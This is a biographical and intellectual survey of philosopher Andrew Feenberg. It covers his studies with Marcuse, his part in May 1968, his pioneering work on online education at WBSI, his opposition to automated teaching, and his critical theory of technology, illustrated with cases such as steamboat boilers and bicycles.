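# Andrew Feenberg: Career, Books and Work in Online Education

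## Education, Marcuse and May 1968

Andrew Feenberg, born in New York in 1943, is an American philosopher of technology. He argues that choices about the design of machines and technical systems are political, and that the people who live with those systems should help make those choices. In a textbook, Verkerk, Hoogland and colleagues call him one of the best-known contemporary philosophers of technology. Unlike most of the others, he trained in critical theory, a German tradition of social thought that he learned from Herbert Marcuse.

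### From chemistry to Lukács

Feenberg's father was a theoretical physicist, and Feenberg grew up around his laboratory. As a child he saw cyclotrons (machines that accelerate particles) and nuclear power plants, and he spent most of his adolescence on chemistry, according to *The Bursting Boiler of Digital Education* (2015), Feenberg and Jandrić's published conversation. At college he took up philosophy and was attracted to work critical of science and technology.

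Feenberg's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a B.A. from Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore in 1965 and, during the degree, a year at the University of Paris in 1963–64. There he worked on Martin Heidegger and Georg Lukács with Lucien Goldmann, a Marxist philosopher and sociologist of literature.

Lukács was a Hungarian Marxist whose *History and Class Consciousness* (1923) centres on reification, in which social relations come to look like fixed things governed by their own laws. He started from Marx's analysis of the commodity. The price of a coat looks like a property of the coat, though it results from dealings among owners, workers and buyers. Lukács held that under capitalism the same appearance spreads from the market to the factory, the courts and the civil service, wherever people break an activity into parts they can calculate. A worker treats the pace of the assembly line much as a farmer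 treats the weather, as something to predict, adapt to and perhaps profit from, but not to change. The "laws" do hold as long as everyone behaves accordingly, so the appearance is not simply a mistake. Lukács thought that workers could break out because the system treats their own labour as a commodity. When they understand the system, they also understand their own position in it, and since the system consists of what people do, that understanding can lead them to act differently.

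Feenberg therefore knew this argument before he met Marcuse, which was unusual for an American of his age. In a 2021 podcast interview, Below the Radar's *Marcuse and the Rise of the New Left*, he recalled that hardly anyone on the American student left had heard of *History and Class Consciousness*, apart from a few who had studied in Europe.

### Marcuse and *One-Dimensional Man*

Feenberg wanted to study existentialism and the rest of continental philosophy, but he could not find a graduate school with more than one person to teach it. A friend told him about a man named Marcuse, who was working on a synthesis of Marx and Freud at the new University of California campus in San Diego (UCSD). Feenberg recalled on Below the Radar that he replied, "any place crazy enough to hire that guy is crazy enough for me." He arrived with a federal fellowship in 1965, the same year Marcuse moved there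 from Brandeis University.

Marcuse, born in Berlin in 1898, had studied under Heidegger and then joined the Frankfurt School, the group of German Marxist thinkers around the Institute for Social Research that included Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer. He left Germany after Hitler came to power and spent the war analysing the Nazi regime for the Office of Strategic Services, the CIA's predecessor. The Frankfurt School had seen revolutions fail in Europe after the First World War and fascism succeed. As Feenberg explained to Jandrić, its members responded by asking how consumerism and the mass media control what people think. Their critical theory judges a society by the possibilities it holds back as well as by the facts. For example, a critical theorist may accept that a factory runs efficiently but also ask what the same machines and skills could do for the people who work there.

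In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), Marcuse applied this standard to rich industrial countries. Marx had expected workers to overthrow capitalism, but Marcuse observed that it now supplied them with goods and comforts, which gave them reasons to defend it. Opposition weakens when the system, in his phrase, "delivers the goods." Domination also looks different, because orders that once came openly from a master now come as technical requirements, which seem pointless to protest against. This reasoning underlies technocracy, rule justified by technical expertise, which treats political choices as if they had one correct technical answer.

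Feenberg finds two criticisms of technology in Marcuse's work. The first examines how everyday social arrangements get built into ideas that pass for neutral science. Marcuse's example was the sociologist Max Weber, who held that efficient management must be bureaucratic. Feenberg explains that this assumes workers who have no share in an enterprise have no interest in its success, so someone has to impose discipline from above. If the ownership changed, this "law" of management might no longer hold. The second criticism goes much further. Marcuse argued that in the worldview of modern natural science only facts count as rational, which hides the potentialities they contain. People who cannot see what their world might become have no basis for criticising it, so Marcuse concluded that science itself would have to change. On Below the Radar, Feenberg called that proposal a speculation "that's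 hard to believe" and said he preferred to build on the first criticism. His preference is understandable, because one can test a claim about how Weber's theory of management incorporated the conditions of the capitalist workplace, but nobody has shown what a science of potentialities would look like.

A second difficulty concerns democracy. If the media manipulate the public as thoroughly as Marcuse supposed, it is hard to see why anyone should trust the public's choices, or who should correct them, and critics called the position elitist. Feenberg grants that Marcuse was "not an enthusiastic democrat," but defends him on the grounds that he had lived through the collapse of the Weimar Republic and then the conformism of 1950s America, when television shaped opinion to a great extent. On this reading, Marcuse thought that the public needs argument and enlightenment, not that someone else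 should rule it. This defence explains his distrust of the public better than it shows who should enlighten it.

### Reading Heidegger, publishing *Alternatives*

Feenberg knew that Marcuse had been Heidegger's student, so he asked Marcuse to read *Being and Time* (1927) with him. The book describes human existence from within, as practical involvement in a world of tools, tasks and other people. The two met every week for a term and read the first of its two divisions. Feenberg sided with Edmund Husserl, Heidegger's teacher and the founder of phenomenology, the careful description of things as they appear in experience. He argued that Heidegger's analysis was close to Husserl's, but Marcuse kept objecting.

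The sessions also bear on how Feenberg reads Marcuse. In a published interview with Frederick Olafson, a colleague at San Diego, Marcuse said that he had been a loyal Heideggerian as a student and had later broken with Heidegger completely. Feenberg thinks Marcuse misremembered both points. In his essays of the late 1920s, Marcuse already criticised Heidegger for writing of "the world" in general, when peasants, the petty bourgeoisie and the bourgeoisie live in different worlds. *One-Dimensional Man* still shows traces of Heidegger and quotes his essay on technology. Feenberg suggests that philosophers of the period had to declare for existentialism or for Marxism, and that Marcuse hid Heidegger's influence because it did not fit that choice. The early essays are good evidence that Marcuse was not a loyal disciple. His motive for hiding the influence is Feenberg's conjecture, though Feenberg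 knew him.

Politics took up much of the rest of their time. Feenberg remembers the student left at San Diego as perhaps twenty-five people when he arrived. They formed the Students of the Independent Left. *Angel of the Apocalypse*, the San Diego Reader's account of Marcuse's years on the campus, puts the group's membership at about a hundred. Some members started a magazine, *Alternatives*, mainly to write about the war in Vietnam. Faculty members gave money, and Marcuse contributed an article, "The Individual in the Great Society," so that, as Feenberg put it, the magazine "could start out with some class." It ran for six issues. Feenberg's first listed article, "Introduction to the Young Lukács," appeared there in the spring of 1966.

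The group belonged to the New Left, the student and anti-war movements of the 1960s that favoured participatory democracy and kept their distance from Soviet communism. Marcuse suited them because he was a Marxist who had written a book against Soviet Marxism. He supported them without directing them. According to the San Diego Reader, he never assigned his own books, and a former student, John Burke, denied that Marcuse had incited anyone. Feenberg remembers him as a serious scholar who felt a strong obligation to the university. After one demonstration, in which students broke down a door to occupy an office, someone paid for the damage anonymously. Feenberg told the San Diego Reader that Marcuse considered it necessary both to break the door and to repair it.

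### Paris, May 1968

Feenberg went back to Paris for 1967–68 to continue studying with Goldmann. He also studied with the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss and with Jacques Derrida, who was not yet famous and was lecturing on Plato to about thirty students. Then the government closed the university, so Feenberg never heard the end of Derrida's argument. Police entered the university and arrested activists. Feenberg joined the students who fought the police to get back in, though he admits that "it wasn't entirely clear" what they meant to do once inside.

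In a lecture in San Diego that May, published as *Herbert Marcuse and the Student Revolts of 1968* (2021), Marcuse said the protest had begun "quite innocently," with demands for university reform. Within weeks some ten million workers were on strike. When students at the Sorbonne learned that workers had seized the Renault plant at Boulogne-Billancourt, they marched there, and Feenberg went along. A photograph from *Paris Match* shows him in the background, reading a leaflet.

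Marcuse arrived in Paris a few days after the unrest began, for a UNESCO conference on Marx. Reporters surrounded him because the press had named him the guru of the revolt. Feenberg thought he looked frightened. A young journalist asked Feenberg to tell Marcuse that he would drive him anywhere he liked, and Feenberg agreed on condition that the journalist asked no questions. Marcuse chose to visit the North Vietnamese delegation to the peace talks, at the Hotel Lutetia, and a delegate came down to talk with him.

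Feenberg says the story of Marcuse as a guru was false, since practically no one in France had read him at the time. That is probably right about France, where the book sold in large numbers only afterwards, but Marcuse's standing was different elsewhere. *Professors*, Time's 1968 profile of Marcuse, describes student leaders in Rome marching behind a banner for Marx, Marcuse and Mao. Feenberg himself recalls seeing Marcuse's face on posters in bookshops all over Italy.

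Feenberg saw May 1968 more as an example of people resisting technocracy from inside it than as a confirmation of Marcuse. In *Remembering the May Events* (1978), he identified four themes of lasting importance: the struggle against technocracy, a more libertarian image of socialism, the rejection of authority relations at work, and an ideological crisis among the "middle strata," the salaried employees and professionals. The last theme is hard to reconcile with *One-Dimensional Man*. Marcuse had looked for revolt chiefly among people whom the system excluded, such as racial minorities and the poor of the Third World, along with students and artists. But some planners and research staff, who worked within the system, also went on strike in May.

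Feenberg later assembled the evidence with Jim Freedman, who had also taken part, in *When Poetry Ruled the Streets* (2001). The book combines a narrative of the month with translated documents, grouped under technocracy and student revolt, service to the people, the alliance of workers and students, and self-management, in which workers run their own workplaces. One document comes from the residents of an expensive new housing complex at Maine-Montparnasse, among them an economist, a psychologist and several executives. They had never spoken to the workers around them. In May they set up a telephone tree for the strikers at the postal sorting office, who rang four tenants, each of whom rang four more, so that help could arrive within minutes. They also took coffee every night to the pickets on a building site, but the strike there failed when management organised a dubious vote. The episode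 shows that the revolt reached well into the middle class but could do little against an employer with a plan. In his foreword, the philosopher Douglas Kellner similarly argues that the movement as a whole never built lasting political organisations and that President de Gaulle outmanoeuvred it.

The originals are in Simon Fraser University's *The May Events Archive*, an online collection of leaflets, magazines and newspapers that Feenberg picked up "more or less at random" at demonstrations and rallies. The collection therefore doesn't reflect any one party's selection, but it is limited to the places where one sympathetic student happened to be. The movement communicated mainly through mimeographed leaflets. Feenberg told Jandrić that these were "our equivalent of Facebook and Twitter," and added that nobody had ever talked of a "Mimeo Revolution." In his view, cheap printing mattered in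 1968 but did not cause the revolt.

### The doctorate, and whether the university "fired" Marcuse

Feenberg left Paris to teach for a year at Duke University, then took a post at San Diego State in 1969 with his thesis, *The Dialectics of Theory and Practice*, unfinished. He had been drawn to Lukács by the question of whether philosophy can solve its problems by thought alone or whether some can be solved only by changing society. While working on the thesis, he published articles on reification and on Lukács's critique of orthodox Marxism. He later called the line of thought that holds social change necessary the philosophy of praxis. In a 2018 interview in Historical Materialism, *Praxis and Critical Theory*, he traced it back to the early Marx, who spoke of the "realisation" of philosophy.

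Feenberg's CV and the San Diego Reader date his doctorate to 1973, while an online encyclopedia entry gives 1972. The CV is the better authority, since it gives 1973 for both the doctorate and the dissertation.

Feenberg has also said, on Below the Radar, that the administration resisted outside pressure for a while but "finally succeeded in firing Marcuse," and that he thinks he and Ricky Sherover were the last two students to take degrees with Marcuse afterwards. The record of the appointment is more complicated. Marcuse was past the normal retirement age when San Diego hired him on a renewable three-year contract. In the summer of 1968 the local posts of the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, demanded his removal and offered $20,000 to buy out the contract. Marcuse received a death threat signed "Ku Klux Klan." The chancellor, William McGill, ordered a review and in February 1969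 renewed the appointment for one year. *Chancellor McGill announces reappointment of Marcuse* (1969) praises him as one of the leading philosophers in the world, but also announces that all existing commitments to over-age professors would end in June 1970 and that a fixed retirement age would follow.

The University of California's governing board, the regents, let the renewal stand, although a substantial number of them recorded their strong disapproval. Marcuse's contract ran out in June 1970, when he was seventy-one and the new age limit was seventy. According to the San Diego Reader, he kept his office and went on teaching informally.

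So the university declined to extend Marcuse's temporary contract, but did not dismiss him. The rule it applied covered every professor in his position, and San Diego had more such professors than any other campus of the university. Yet McGill announced the rule in the same statement as the renewal, and gave the difficulties of "the Marcuse case" as a reason for the rule. *Herbert Marcuse as an Activist* says he was "retired unceremoniously" and barred from teaching courses. That description is more accurate than "fired", and it conveys the mood better than the official wording used by Henry Allison, the chairman of the philosophy department, who wrote in his *Personal statement from Henry Allison regarding the death of Herbert Marcuse* (1979) that Marcuse had "officially retired" in 1970.

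Allison's statement also casts some doubt on the other half of Feenberg's recollection. Allison wrote that Marcuse actively directed doctoral dissertations until his death, six years after Feenberg took his degree. But Allison named no later students, and Feenberg may well have been among the last students Marcuse took on before 1970.

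## San Diego State and the first online courses

Feenberg taught philosophy at San Diego State University from 1969 to 2003, according to his CV and a biography from Simon Fraser University. The summary of his Below the Radar interview gives 2002 as the year he left. He taught at Duke in 1968–69, before he came to San Diego State, although the biography lists Duke among the visits he made during his years there.

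Feenberg often worked at other universities. In 1972–73 he taught in the French department of the State University of New York at Buffalo, and that autumn he published his first article on the May Events. He spent 1984–85 as a research associate at the University of Paris-Dauphine, working on a project for the French telecommunications administration about leading discussions on computer networks. He returned to the university as a visiting professor in 1987 and 1989. In the summer of 2001 he taught at the University of Tokyo. By then he had been publishing on the Japanese philosopher Nishida Kitarō for more than a decade.

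Two small research institutes in La Jolla, a district of San Diego, influenced Feenberg's philosophy of technology more than any of these visits. He told Jandrić that he began working with institutes in medicine and computing in the late 1970s, though the earliest such post on his CV dates from 1980. Until then he had known technology mainly from his father's laboratory and from philosophers who criticised it. Marcuse had written about technology in general, but at the institutes Feenberg could watch people struggle with particular systems. He describes his theory as an attempt to combine what he learned from philosophy with what he learned at the institutes.

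### Patients and experiments

From 1980 to 1982 Feenberg directed humanities programs at the Center for Neurologic Study. Its patients included people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. ALS has no cure and usually kills within a few years, so an experimental drug may be the only treatment a doctor can offer.

Feenberg's *On being a human subject* (1992) is about the position of patients in medical research. A person with ALS who enters a drug trial wants help, while the researchers want knowledge that will mostly benefit later patients. The researchers usually give a placebo to some patients, chosen at random, and don't let anyone know who receives what. This makes the results trustworthy, but a dying person may spend their last good months on a placebo. Medical ethics has traditionally dealt with this by protecting patients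 from researchers through consent forms and limits on risk.

Feenberg thought that patients want more than protection. Medicine owes people care as well as cure, and someone with no remaining treatment may have good reasons to join a trial that is unlikely to save them. Taking part can bring close medical attention, a better understanding of the disease and a chance to contribute something. If patients have interests of their own in an experiment, researchers owe them more than a consent form, including some say in how the experiment works.

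The AIDS epidemic gave Feenberg a public example. *The guinea pigs who fashioned their trials*, a Times Higher Education review of Steven Epstein's history of AIDS research, describes how the San Francisco activist Martin Delaney had once taken part in a trial of a drug that cured him but damaged the nerves in his feet. The researchers stopped the trial because of the side effects, but Delaney thought the cure was worth the damage, and he later argued that patients should judge which risks were worth taking. During the 1980s he and others changed how the Food and Drug Administration and the National Institutes of Health tested drugs.

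Feenberg told Jandrić that this was a turning point in clinical research, and that he first developed his broad idea of democracy while working on medical experiments. He counts lawsuits, boycotts, demonstrations and even hacking as democratic participation when they give people influence over a technical system that affects them. In *What Sort of Ethics Does Technology Require?*, the philosopher Gerald Doppelt credits him with showing that lay groups ask who designed a technology, for what purpose and whom it disadvantages, and that their questions sometimes change the technology.

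One difficulty with this argument is that the patients negotiating are those who are ill now, while future patients, who most need a reliable answer about whether the drug works, have no one to speak for them. Delaney's bargain looks reasonable partly because his drug did work. Patients also differ in their power to bargain. Many people with AIDS already belonged to a politically organised community, but ALS takes away the ability to travel and often to speak. Feenberg and the center's staff later worked on a modest remedy, which they presented at a conference in Dublin. *The Online Patient Meeting* (Feenberg, 1995) describes discussions among patients over computer networks, sometimes with physicians taking part.

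### Teaching executives by modem

By then Feenberg had long experience of such discussions from the Western Behavioral Sciences Institute (WBSI), where he was a research associate from 1981 to 1991. Richard Farson and two colleagues founded the institute in 1958 to study human relationships (Walker, 2021). The psychologist Carl Rogers later joined, and the institute became known for encounter groups, in which people talk openly about their feelings. In 1981 Farson, its president, was looking for a new direction and planned a School of Management and Strategic Studies for senior executives who could not leave their jobs for long.

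The school taught through computer conferencing, the forerunner of the web forum. Participants wrote in a shared file on a central computer, where the whole group could read and answer every message, whereas an email is addressed to a particular person.

The first session began in January 1982 with eight participants, as Feenberg recalls in *Building a Global Network* (1993). They included a Los Angeles city councilman, a director of Venezuela's national oil company and the presidents of several small technology companies. Faculty and staff outnumbered the participants at the opening seminar. The two-year program cost nearly $25,000 and had four six-month terms. Each term opened with a week in La Jolla, where participants met the teachers and learned to use the computer. They then went home and took month-long online courses on subjects such as the global economy or technology and development.

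They connected to a conferencing system at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, using Apple computers with 48K of memory and 300-baud modems. Feenberg calls the computers Apple IIe's, but Apple didn't release that model until 1983, and given the 48K of memory they were probably the earlier Apple II Plus. The modems transmitted about thirty characters a second, so a full screen of text took about a minute to appear. The instructions for signing on filled a page.

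Nobody knew how to teach online. Some professors posted written lectures, which people read without answering. Others asked brief questions and then waited days for replies. A teacher in a classroom can see puzzled faces, but an online teacher couldn't tell whether silence meant fascination, confusion or a broken modem. Participants also found it harder to admit in writing that they hadn't understood.

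Feenberg, with encouragement from two consultants, Peter and Trudy Johnson-Lenz, tried opening a course with several screens of explicit ground rules, followed by problems and questions with specific examples. People began to reply. The faculty concluded that participants needed a familiar situation to imitate, and chose the college seminar. Teachers kept messages to a page or two and answered any message that nobody else had answered. A typical month had 100 to 200 messages.

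The moderator's hardest job was to hold the discussion together. Online conferences often contain several conversations at once, because people join at different times and reply to different points. A moderator who keeps calling participants to order drives them away, but without any guidance they write monologues instead of replying to one another. Feenberg's solution was the "weaving comment," an occasional message that identifies common themes in what people have written and suggests where the discussion might go next. He called weaving "the key to online pedagogy." New teachers first joined a conference led by someone else, so that they knew what it was like to be a student before leading their own.

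The group more than doubled by the second term and eventually had over 150 participants from 26 countries. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation and the US Army sent new people every year. Feenberg thinks the early troubles helped, because participants who had rescued the program came to regard it as theirs. In 1985 some of them started a private conference about their own lives. One member discussed losing his job as a vice president, and another, who was dying of cancer, stayed online with the group until the end. The psychologist who led the conference found that members supported each other more than people in ordinary encounter groups but revealed less about themselves. He put this down to their commitment to staying together. The institute closed in November 1991, after losing several important sources of funding during a recession.

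This insider's account rests on memory and on what participants said, and it includes no measure of what they learned. The students were also unusual in being senior, articulate and able to meet in person twice a year. The program is therefore good evidence that written discussion can keep a scattered group of adults together for years, but weak evidence about how it would suit an eighteen-year-old learning calculus. Feenberg himself says that some of its lessons matter less for technical subjects.

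### Software with the wrong users in mind

Engineers had designed the conferencing software for people like themselves, who valued powerful commands, but the executives wanted simple ones. The software also presented every discussion in the same neutral format, whether the group was a class or a committee. WBSI's first technical director, Darrell Icenogle, therefore added a layer of simplified commands.

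In 1983, WBSI ran a six-month conference on productivity for fifty chief executives of Fortune 500 companies, at the invitation of the Department of Commerce. It expected them to be the most difficult users it could find. It gave them a program that signed on automatically and sent or fetched messages with a single key, and most of them managed to take part.

DEC then paid WBSI in 1987 to evaluate its own conferencing program, VAX Notes. The work led to a paper that Feenberg wrote with the communication scholar Beryl Bellman on the social side of computer conferencing. They compared the software to a building. Architects need to know who will use the rooms before they can decide where to put the walls and doors, and conferencing software likewise has to suit its users, since a class needs different tools from a team managing a project. DEC built an experimental version of the interface WBSI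 had proposed, but it was slow and clumsy, which Feenberg blamed on the old engineering culture. The episode anticipates what he later called a technical code, a design standard with a social interest built into it.

### Was it the first?

Feenberg told Jandrić, "I was there when we created the first online education program." In his 1993 chapter, he more carefully calls it "one of the earliest educational experiments in international networking" and the first program to use the computer as the main means of delivery, and he mentions two forerunners. One was a single English writing course, offered in 1981 on The Source, a commercial online service. The other was informal experimentation on PLATO, a teaching system that the University of Illinois started in 1960 and the company Control Data later sold.

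PLATO is the more serious rival. Students had taken lessons at its terminals long before 1982, so the computer was already a main means of teaching them. But they mostly worked through material that the program presented. At WBSI, teachers and students in different countries conducted a whole series of courses by writing to each other, which neither forerunner did. The claim therefore holds if "online education" means a program of this kind, but not if it means any teaching by computer. Walker also calls WBSI's program the first online one, but she relies largely on Feenberg's chapter, so her agreement adds little support.

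The school also gave no degrees and depended on its weeks in La Jolla. Universities soon ran their own online classes, including the New School for Social Research in New York, where Feenberg taught one in 1985. Farson led the planning of the program, and Feenberg belonged to the design team. The summary of the Below the Radar interview accurately says that Feenberg "participated in the creation" of the program.

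### What Minitel users did

Feenberg worked in Paris during the rise of Minitel, a small terminal that the French telecommunications administration gave to telephone subscribers in the 1980s. Its planners intended it for looking up telephone numbers and other information at home. Hackers introduced messaging, which became so popular that at one point it brought in nearly half of the system's revenues. Feenberg published a study of the case, "From Information to Communication," in 1992.

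In *Whither Educational Technology?*, Feenberg (1999) argued against technological determinism, the belief that an invention has fixed social consequences. Most programmers had seen computers as machines for calculating and storing information, and thought other uses trivial or wasteful. People outside the profession turned them into a medium of communication because they wanted to talk to each other. Innovations therefore present "a choice, not a destiny." Feenberg called such changes subversive rationalization, and later democratic rationalization. In *Subversive Rationalization* (1992), he names medicine and education among the fields in which technology now supports power and to which democracy should extend.

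Minitel is a weaker example of democracy than the AIDS trials, however. Messaging made money, so the people who ran the system had little reason to stop it, whereas AIDS activists had to overcome the resistance of government agencies. Minitel shows that users can find a purpose the designers missed, but not that they can get their way against the owners' interests.

### The quarrel over automated teaching

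In the late 1990s Feenberg learned that online education was coming to San Diego State, sponsored by Microsoft, Hughes Aircraft, Fujitsu and MCI. Under the plan, called CETI, $300 million would have been spent on networks for the state university system, and the companies would have sold packaged courses for a profit. Feenberg (1999), in *Distance Learning*, recalls asking the system's chancellor, Charles Reed, what model of teaching the plan was based on. "We've got the engineering plan," Reed replied, adding that the faculty could figure out what to do with it. Faculty and students protested, the companies withdrew one by one, and the plan collapsed.

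Feenberg disagreed with many of the protesters too. The best-known critic of online education was the historian David Noble. A condensed version of his essay "Digital Diploma Mills" appeared in Noble, Shneiderman and colleagues' *Technology in Education* (1998). Noble attacked the commercialisation of universities, and Times Higher Education's *Distance learning dismissed as just empty promises* (2000) quotes his view that distance education was "not so much technology-driven as profit-driven." Feenberg shared Noble's worry about profit but thought that rejecting online education altogether ignored what had worked at WBSI.

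Supporters of automated courses argued that they would save money and widen access. Teachers' pay is the largest item in most university budgets. A packaged course is expensive to make, but adding another thousand students costs very little, while a live teacher must be paid every time the course runs. The consultants Coopers & Lybrand estimated that just 25 packaged courses could cover half of community-college enrolments and 35 percent of those at four-year colleges. Adults with jobs could study at home at their own pace, and colleges could take more students without new buildings. Salon (2005) quotes the head of Seton Hall University's online program, who said that the best market was "the working professional." Some of these students might otherwise be unable to take a course at all.

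Feenberg replied that the plan misunderstood teaching. It separated "content," which a few star professors would record, from "delivery," which software and cheap tutors would handle. But a teacher has to respond to questions and misunderstandings that nobody can predict. He compared the plan to nineteenth-century factory management and quoted Andrew Ure, who in 1835 had recommended machinery because skilled workers were "self-willed and intractable." He preferred what the business scholar Shoshana Zuboff called "informating," using computers to help skilled people do more instead of replacing them.

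He also thought administrators were wrong to choose video, which gives a poor copy of a classroom because it can't reproduce a chance meeting on the way in or a glance that shows boredom. Writing needs very little bandwidth, and people have used it for centuries to present themselves and explain difficult ideas at a distance. He therefore thought online courses should be built around written discussion, with recordings and graphics replacing the lecture and the textbook but not the teacher.

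Feenberg conceded that courses of this kind "will probably not cut costs very much." He agreed that online courses would be a blessing for people who could not attend college. He blamed his own profession for leaving adult students to administrators, who relied on part-time staff. Between 1970 and 1995, the number of full-time teachers had grown by about half, while the number of part-timers had grown two and a half times.

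Some of his evidence has aged badly. He pointed out that Western Governors University, then a new online institution, had spent $9.5 million and attracted only ten enrolments in its first weeks, but it now has well over 100,000 students. He also argued that repeated failures to automate teaching, with educational television and early teaching programs, left little reason to expect success, but software can now answer a student's questions in fluent prose. His argument about who should design teaching systems holds up better because it does not depend on the limits of machines. The access objection is harder for him to answer, since he explains why students are better off with a teacher but not who will pay for one.

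From 2001 to 2004 Feenberg led the development of TextWeaver, software for online discussion forums, with a grant from the US Department of Education. Its name recalls the weaving comments of the 1980s. He presented the design in a 2002 paper with Cindy Xin. A further grant in 2004–05 paid for adapting the software to Moodle, a free platform for running courses, and Simon Fraser University's page on Feenberg links to a later web version, Marginalia. From 2007 to 2010 he led a project, "Arranging the virtual chairs," to study whether structured features in a forum help students have good discussions. The project drew on the comparison with buildings from his work for DEC.

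By 2015 Feenberg's tone had hardened. He told Jandrić that extending automation to education was "an abomination," because children have a right to learn from human beings, and he dismissed massive open online courses, with their thousands of students, as the latest fad. He also admitted that professors had done little to save the original design. Leading a forum with thirty or forty students takes more time than most teachers have. Smaller classes would have solved the problem, but no one was proposing to spend the savings from online education on them.

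## The main books and their argument

In his books, Feenberg fits his cases of patients, executives and Minitel users into a general theory, which has to reconcile two very different views of technology. Philosophers such as Heidegger and Marcuse saw modern technology as one system that threatens human freedom. Researchers in science and technology studies (STS), a field that uses case studies to examine how social forces shape science and technology, saw many machines with separate histories. In *Pragmatism and Critical Theory of Technology* (Feenberg, 2003), he called mediating between these views "the background agenda of my work."

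### The books

*Lukács, Marx and the Sources of Critical Theory* (1981) compares Lukács with the young Marx. Both held that only social change could solve some philosophical problems, such as the gulf between the mind and the objects it knows. Feenberg explained in the journal *Historical Materialism* that Marx applied this idea to nature as well as society, while Lukács applied it mainly to society. *The Philosophy of Praxis* (2014), a reworking of the 1981 book, follows the idea to Adorno and Marcuse, who kept it as an aim after they stopped expecting a workers' revolution.

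Two later books return to Marcuse. In *Heidegger and Marcuse* (2005), Feenberg tries to work out a philosophy that Marcuse never wrote. The philosopher Jeff Kochan (2006), in *Feenberg and STS*, quotes Feenberg's aim of projecting where Marcuse would have arrived after a few more years under Heidegger's influence. In *The Ruthless Critique of Everything Existing* (2023), Feenberg builds on his view that Heidegger's influence on Marcuse outlasted their break, and argues that phenomenology explains what was distinctive in Marcuse's readings of Marx, Hegel and Freud. Phenomenology also lets Feenberg avoid Marcuse's call for a new science. He thinks Marcuse confused nature as scientists model it with nature as people experience it. Once the two are separated, science can keep its concepts, provided that scientists listen to people affected by problems such as a polluted river. Ian Angus, an emeritus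 professor at Feenberg's own university, found this convincing in his *Book Review*. He also noticed that the critique is narrower than the "everything" in the title suggests, because it leads to the reform of technical systems rather than to the entirely new world Marcuse hoped for.

Feenberg's books on technology start with *Critical Theory of Technology* (1991), which he revised as *Transforming Technology* (2002). He wanted to explain how a society could move towards socialism by changing its machines as well as its property laws, and one chapter imagines the transition. After the Soviet Union fell, he became more interested in whether different national cultures could produce different kinds of modern society. *Alternative Modernity* (1995) explores this question and also contains his studies of Minitel and of AIDS patients.

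In *Questioning Technology* (1999), Feenberg sorts theories by whether they hold that technology carries values and that people can control its development. Heidegger accepted the first claim but not the second, while Feenberg accepts both. *Between Reason and Experience* (2010) collects essays on how technical knowledge and everyday experience can correct each other. *Technosystem* (2017) extends the theory from machines to markets and bureaucracies, which also run on specialised technical knowledge. In *No escape from the technosystem?* (2020), the sociologist Simon Susen describes the book's chapter on the internet, where Feenberg contrasts surveillance and "dispiriting commercialism" with the network's continuing use for public debate and concludes that human action will decide which prevails.

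Feenberg's essays on Japan were collected in 2019 as *Nishida, Kawabata and the Japanese Response to Modernity*. Nishida denied that the West was "advanced" and Asia "backward," and held that different societies exist side by side instead of following one another along a single path. Feenberg accepts this idea but not the politics that went with it, because Japanese thinkers of the period expected their country to lead a harmonious family of nations while it was fighting an imperial war. In *Technology, culture and critical theory* (Feenberg and McCarthy, 2023), an interview with the political scientist Daniel McCarthy, he gave an example of what a culture can add to technology. The Japanese acquired flat fans from China and made them fold to fit in a kimono sleeve. Centuries later, Japanese companies made the fax machine, a large and expensive Western invention, small and cheap enough for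 ordinary buyers.

### More than one design can work

Feenberg's books on technology argue against determinism. He sets out the argument most fully in *Democratic Rationalization*, a later version of his 1992 essay on subversive rationalization. He divides determinism into two theses. The first, unilinear progress, is that a technology develops through a fixed sequence of stages, each more advanced than the last. The second, determination by the base, is that a society has to adapt its institutions to whatever its technology requires. Anyone who accepts both will conclude that modern industry needs bosses and therefore cannot be run democratically.

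Feenberg's first premise is underdetermination, the claim that technical reasons alone do not settle which of several workable designs wins. He gave McCarthy the example of the refrigerator. Early gas and electric models performed about equally well, though many people thought the gas ones were better. Electric refrigerators won largely because the electrical industry was more concentrated and politically influential than the gas industry. Builders then put up new suburbs without gas lines, which left residents no choice.

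Feenberg supports a stronger version of the claim with the history of the bicycle, which he takes from Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, two sociologists of technology. In the nineteenth century, riders could buy a machine with a very high front wheel, which was fast and easy to fall off, or a "safety" bicycle with two equal wheels. Both designs were on sale together for years because young sportsmen wanted speed and other people wanted transport. These groups disagreed about what a bicycle was for, so no engineering test could have shown which design was better. The safety bicycle won and later inventors improved it, so its victory now looks inevitable and the high-wheeler looks like a clumsy ancestor of the modern bicycle.

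If this is right, the thesis of unilinear progress fails, because technology can improve along more than one line. Feenberg doesn't conclude that every design is as good as any other, and he told McCarthy that "some ideas are better than others." His premise is therefore modest, and it has to be established case by case, since a historian who shows that gas refrigerators were a real alternative has shown nothing about jet engines.

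### How a choice becomes a standard

The second premise is that social interests settle the choices that technical reasons leave open. Feenberg's favourite example is the steamboat boiler, the first technology the United States regulated. Boilers often exploded when they were old or when crews pushed them too hard. After several bad accidents in 1816, Philadelphia asked experts how to build safer boilers. The Franklin Institute sent Congress a detailed report in 1837. Boilermakers and shipowners resisted, and they could point out that passengers kept buying tickets. Congress did not pass an effective law until 1852, after about 5,000 people had died. The law required thicker boiler walls and safety valves, and the accident rate fell sharply.

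Engineers had known for years how to build safer boilers, but the law required thicker walls only after society changed its judgment about how safe a boiler had to be. The boiler standard is therefore a technical code in Feenberg's sense, since it made a social value part of what counts as sound engineering. Once a code is in force, people forget the dispute behind it. Engineers come to treat thick walls as a normal part of a proper boiler, and a manufacturer who makes them thinner to save money commits a crime.

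A code can also favour the powerful. To explain how, Feenberg distinguishes two kinds of bias, which Kochan illustrates with examples from education. A school that marks black and white pupils by different standards has a substantive bias. A school that sets everyone the same exam, based on a culture that only some of them grew up in, has a formal bias, because the same rule favours some pupils over others. Feenberg thinks technology is usually biased in this second way. An assembly line is efficient by the ordinary measure of output per dollar, but it achieves this by setting the pace of work and removing the need for skill. Managers need that control over employees who have no stake in the firm. A workers' cooperative might not regard the assembly line as progress.

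Feenberg uses an 1844 debate in the British Parliament to counter the thesis of determination by the base. Lord Ashley wanted to limit the hours that women and children worked in factories. The Home Secretary, Sir James Graham, warned that a shorter day would be fatal in the race with foreign competitors, and opponents called the proposal a "false principle of humanity." Factory owners had designed their machines for small workers and treated child labour as a technical necessity. Parliament restricted it anyway, and industry adapted. Employers made adult labour more intensive, children went to school, and manufacturers eventually designed machines for a better-educated workforce.

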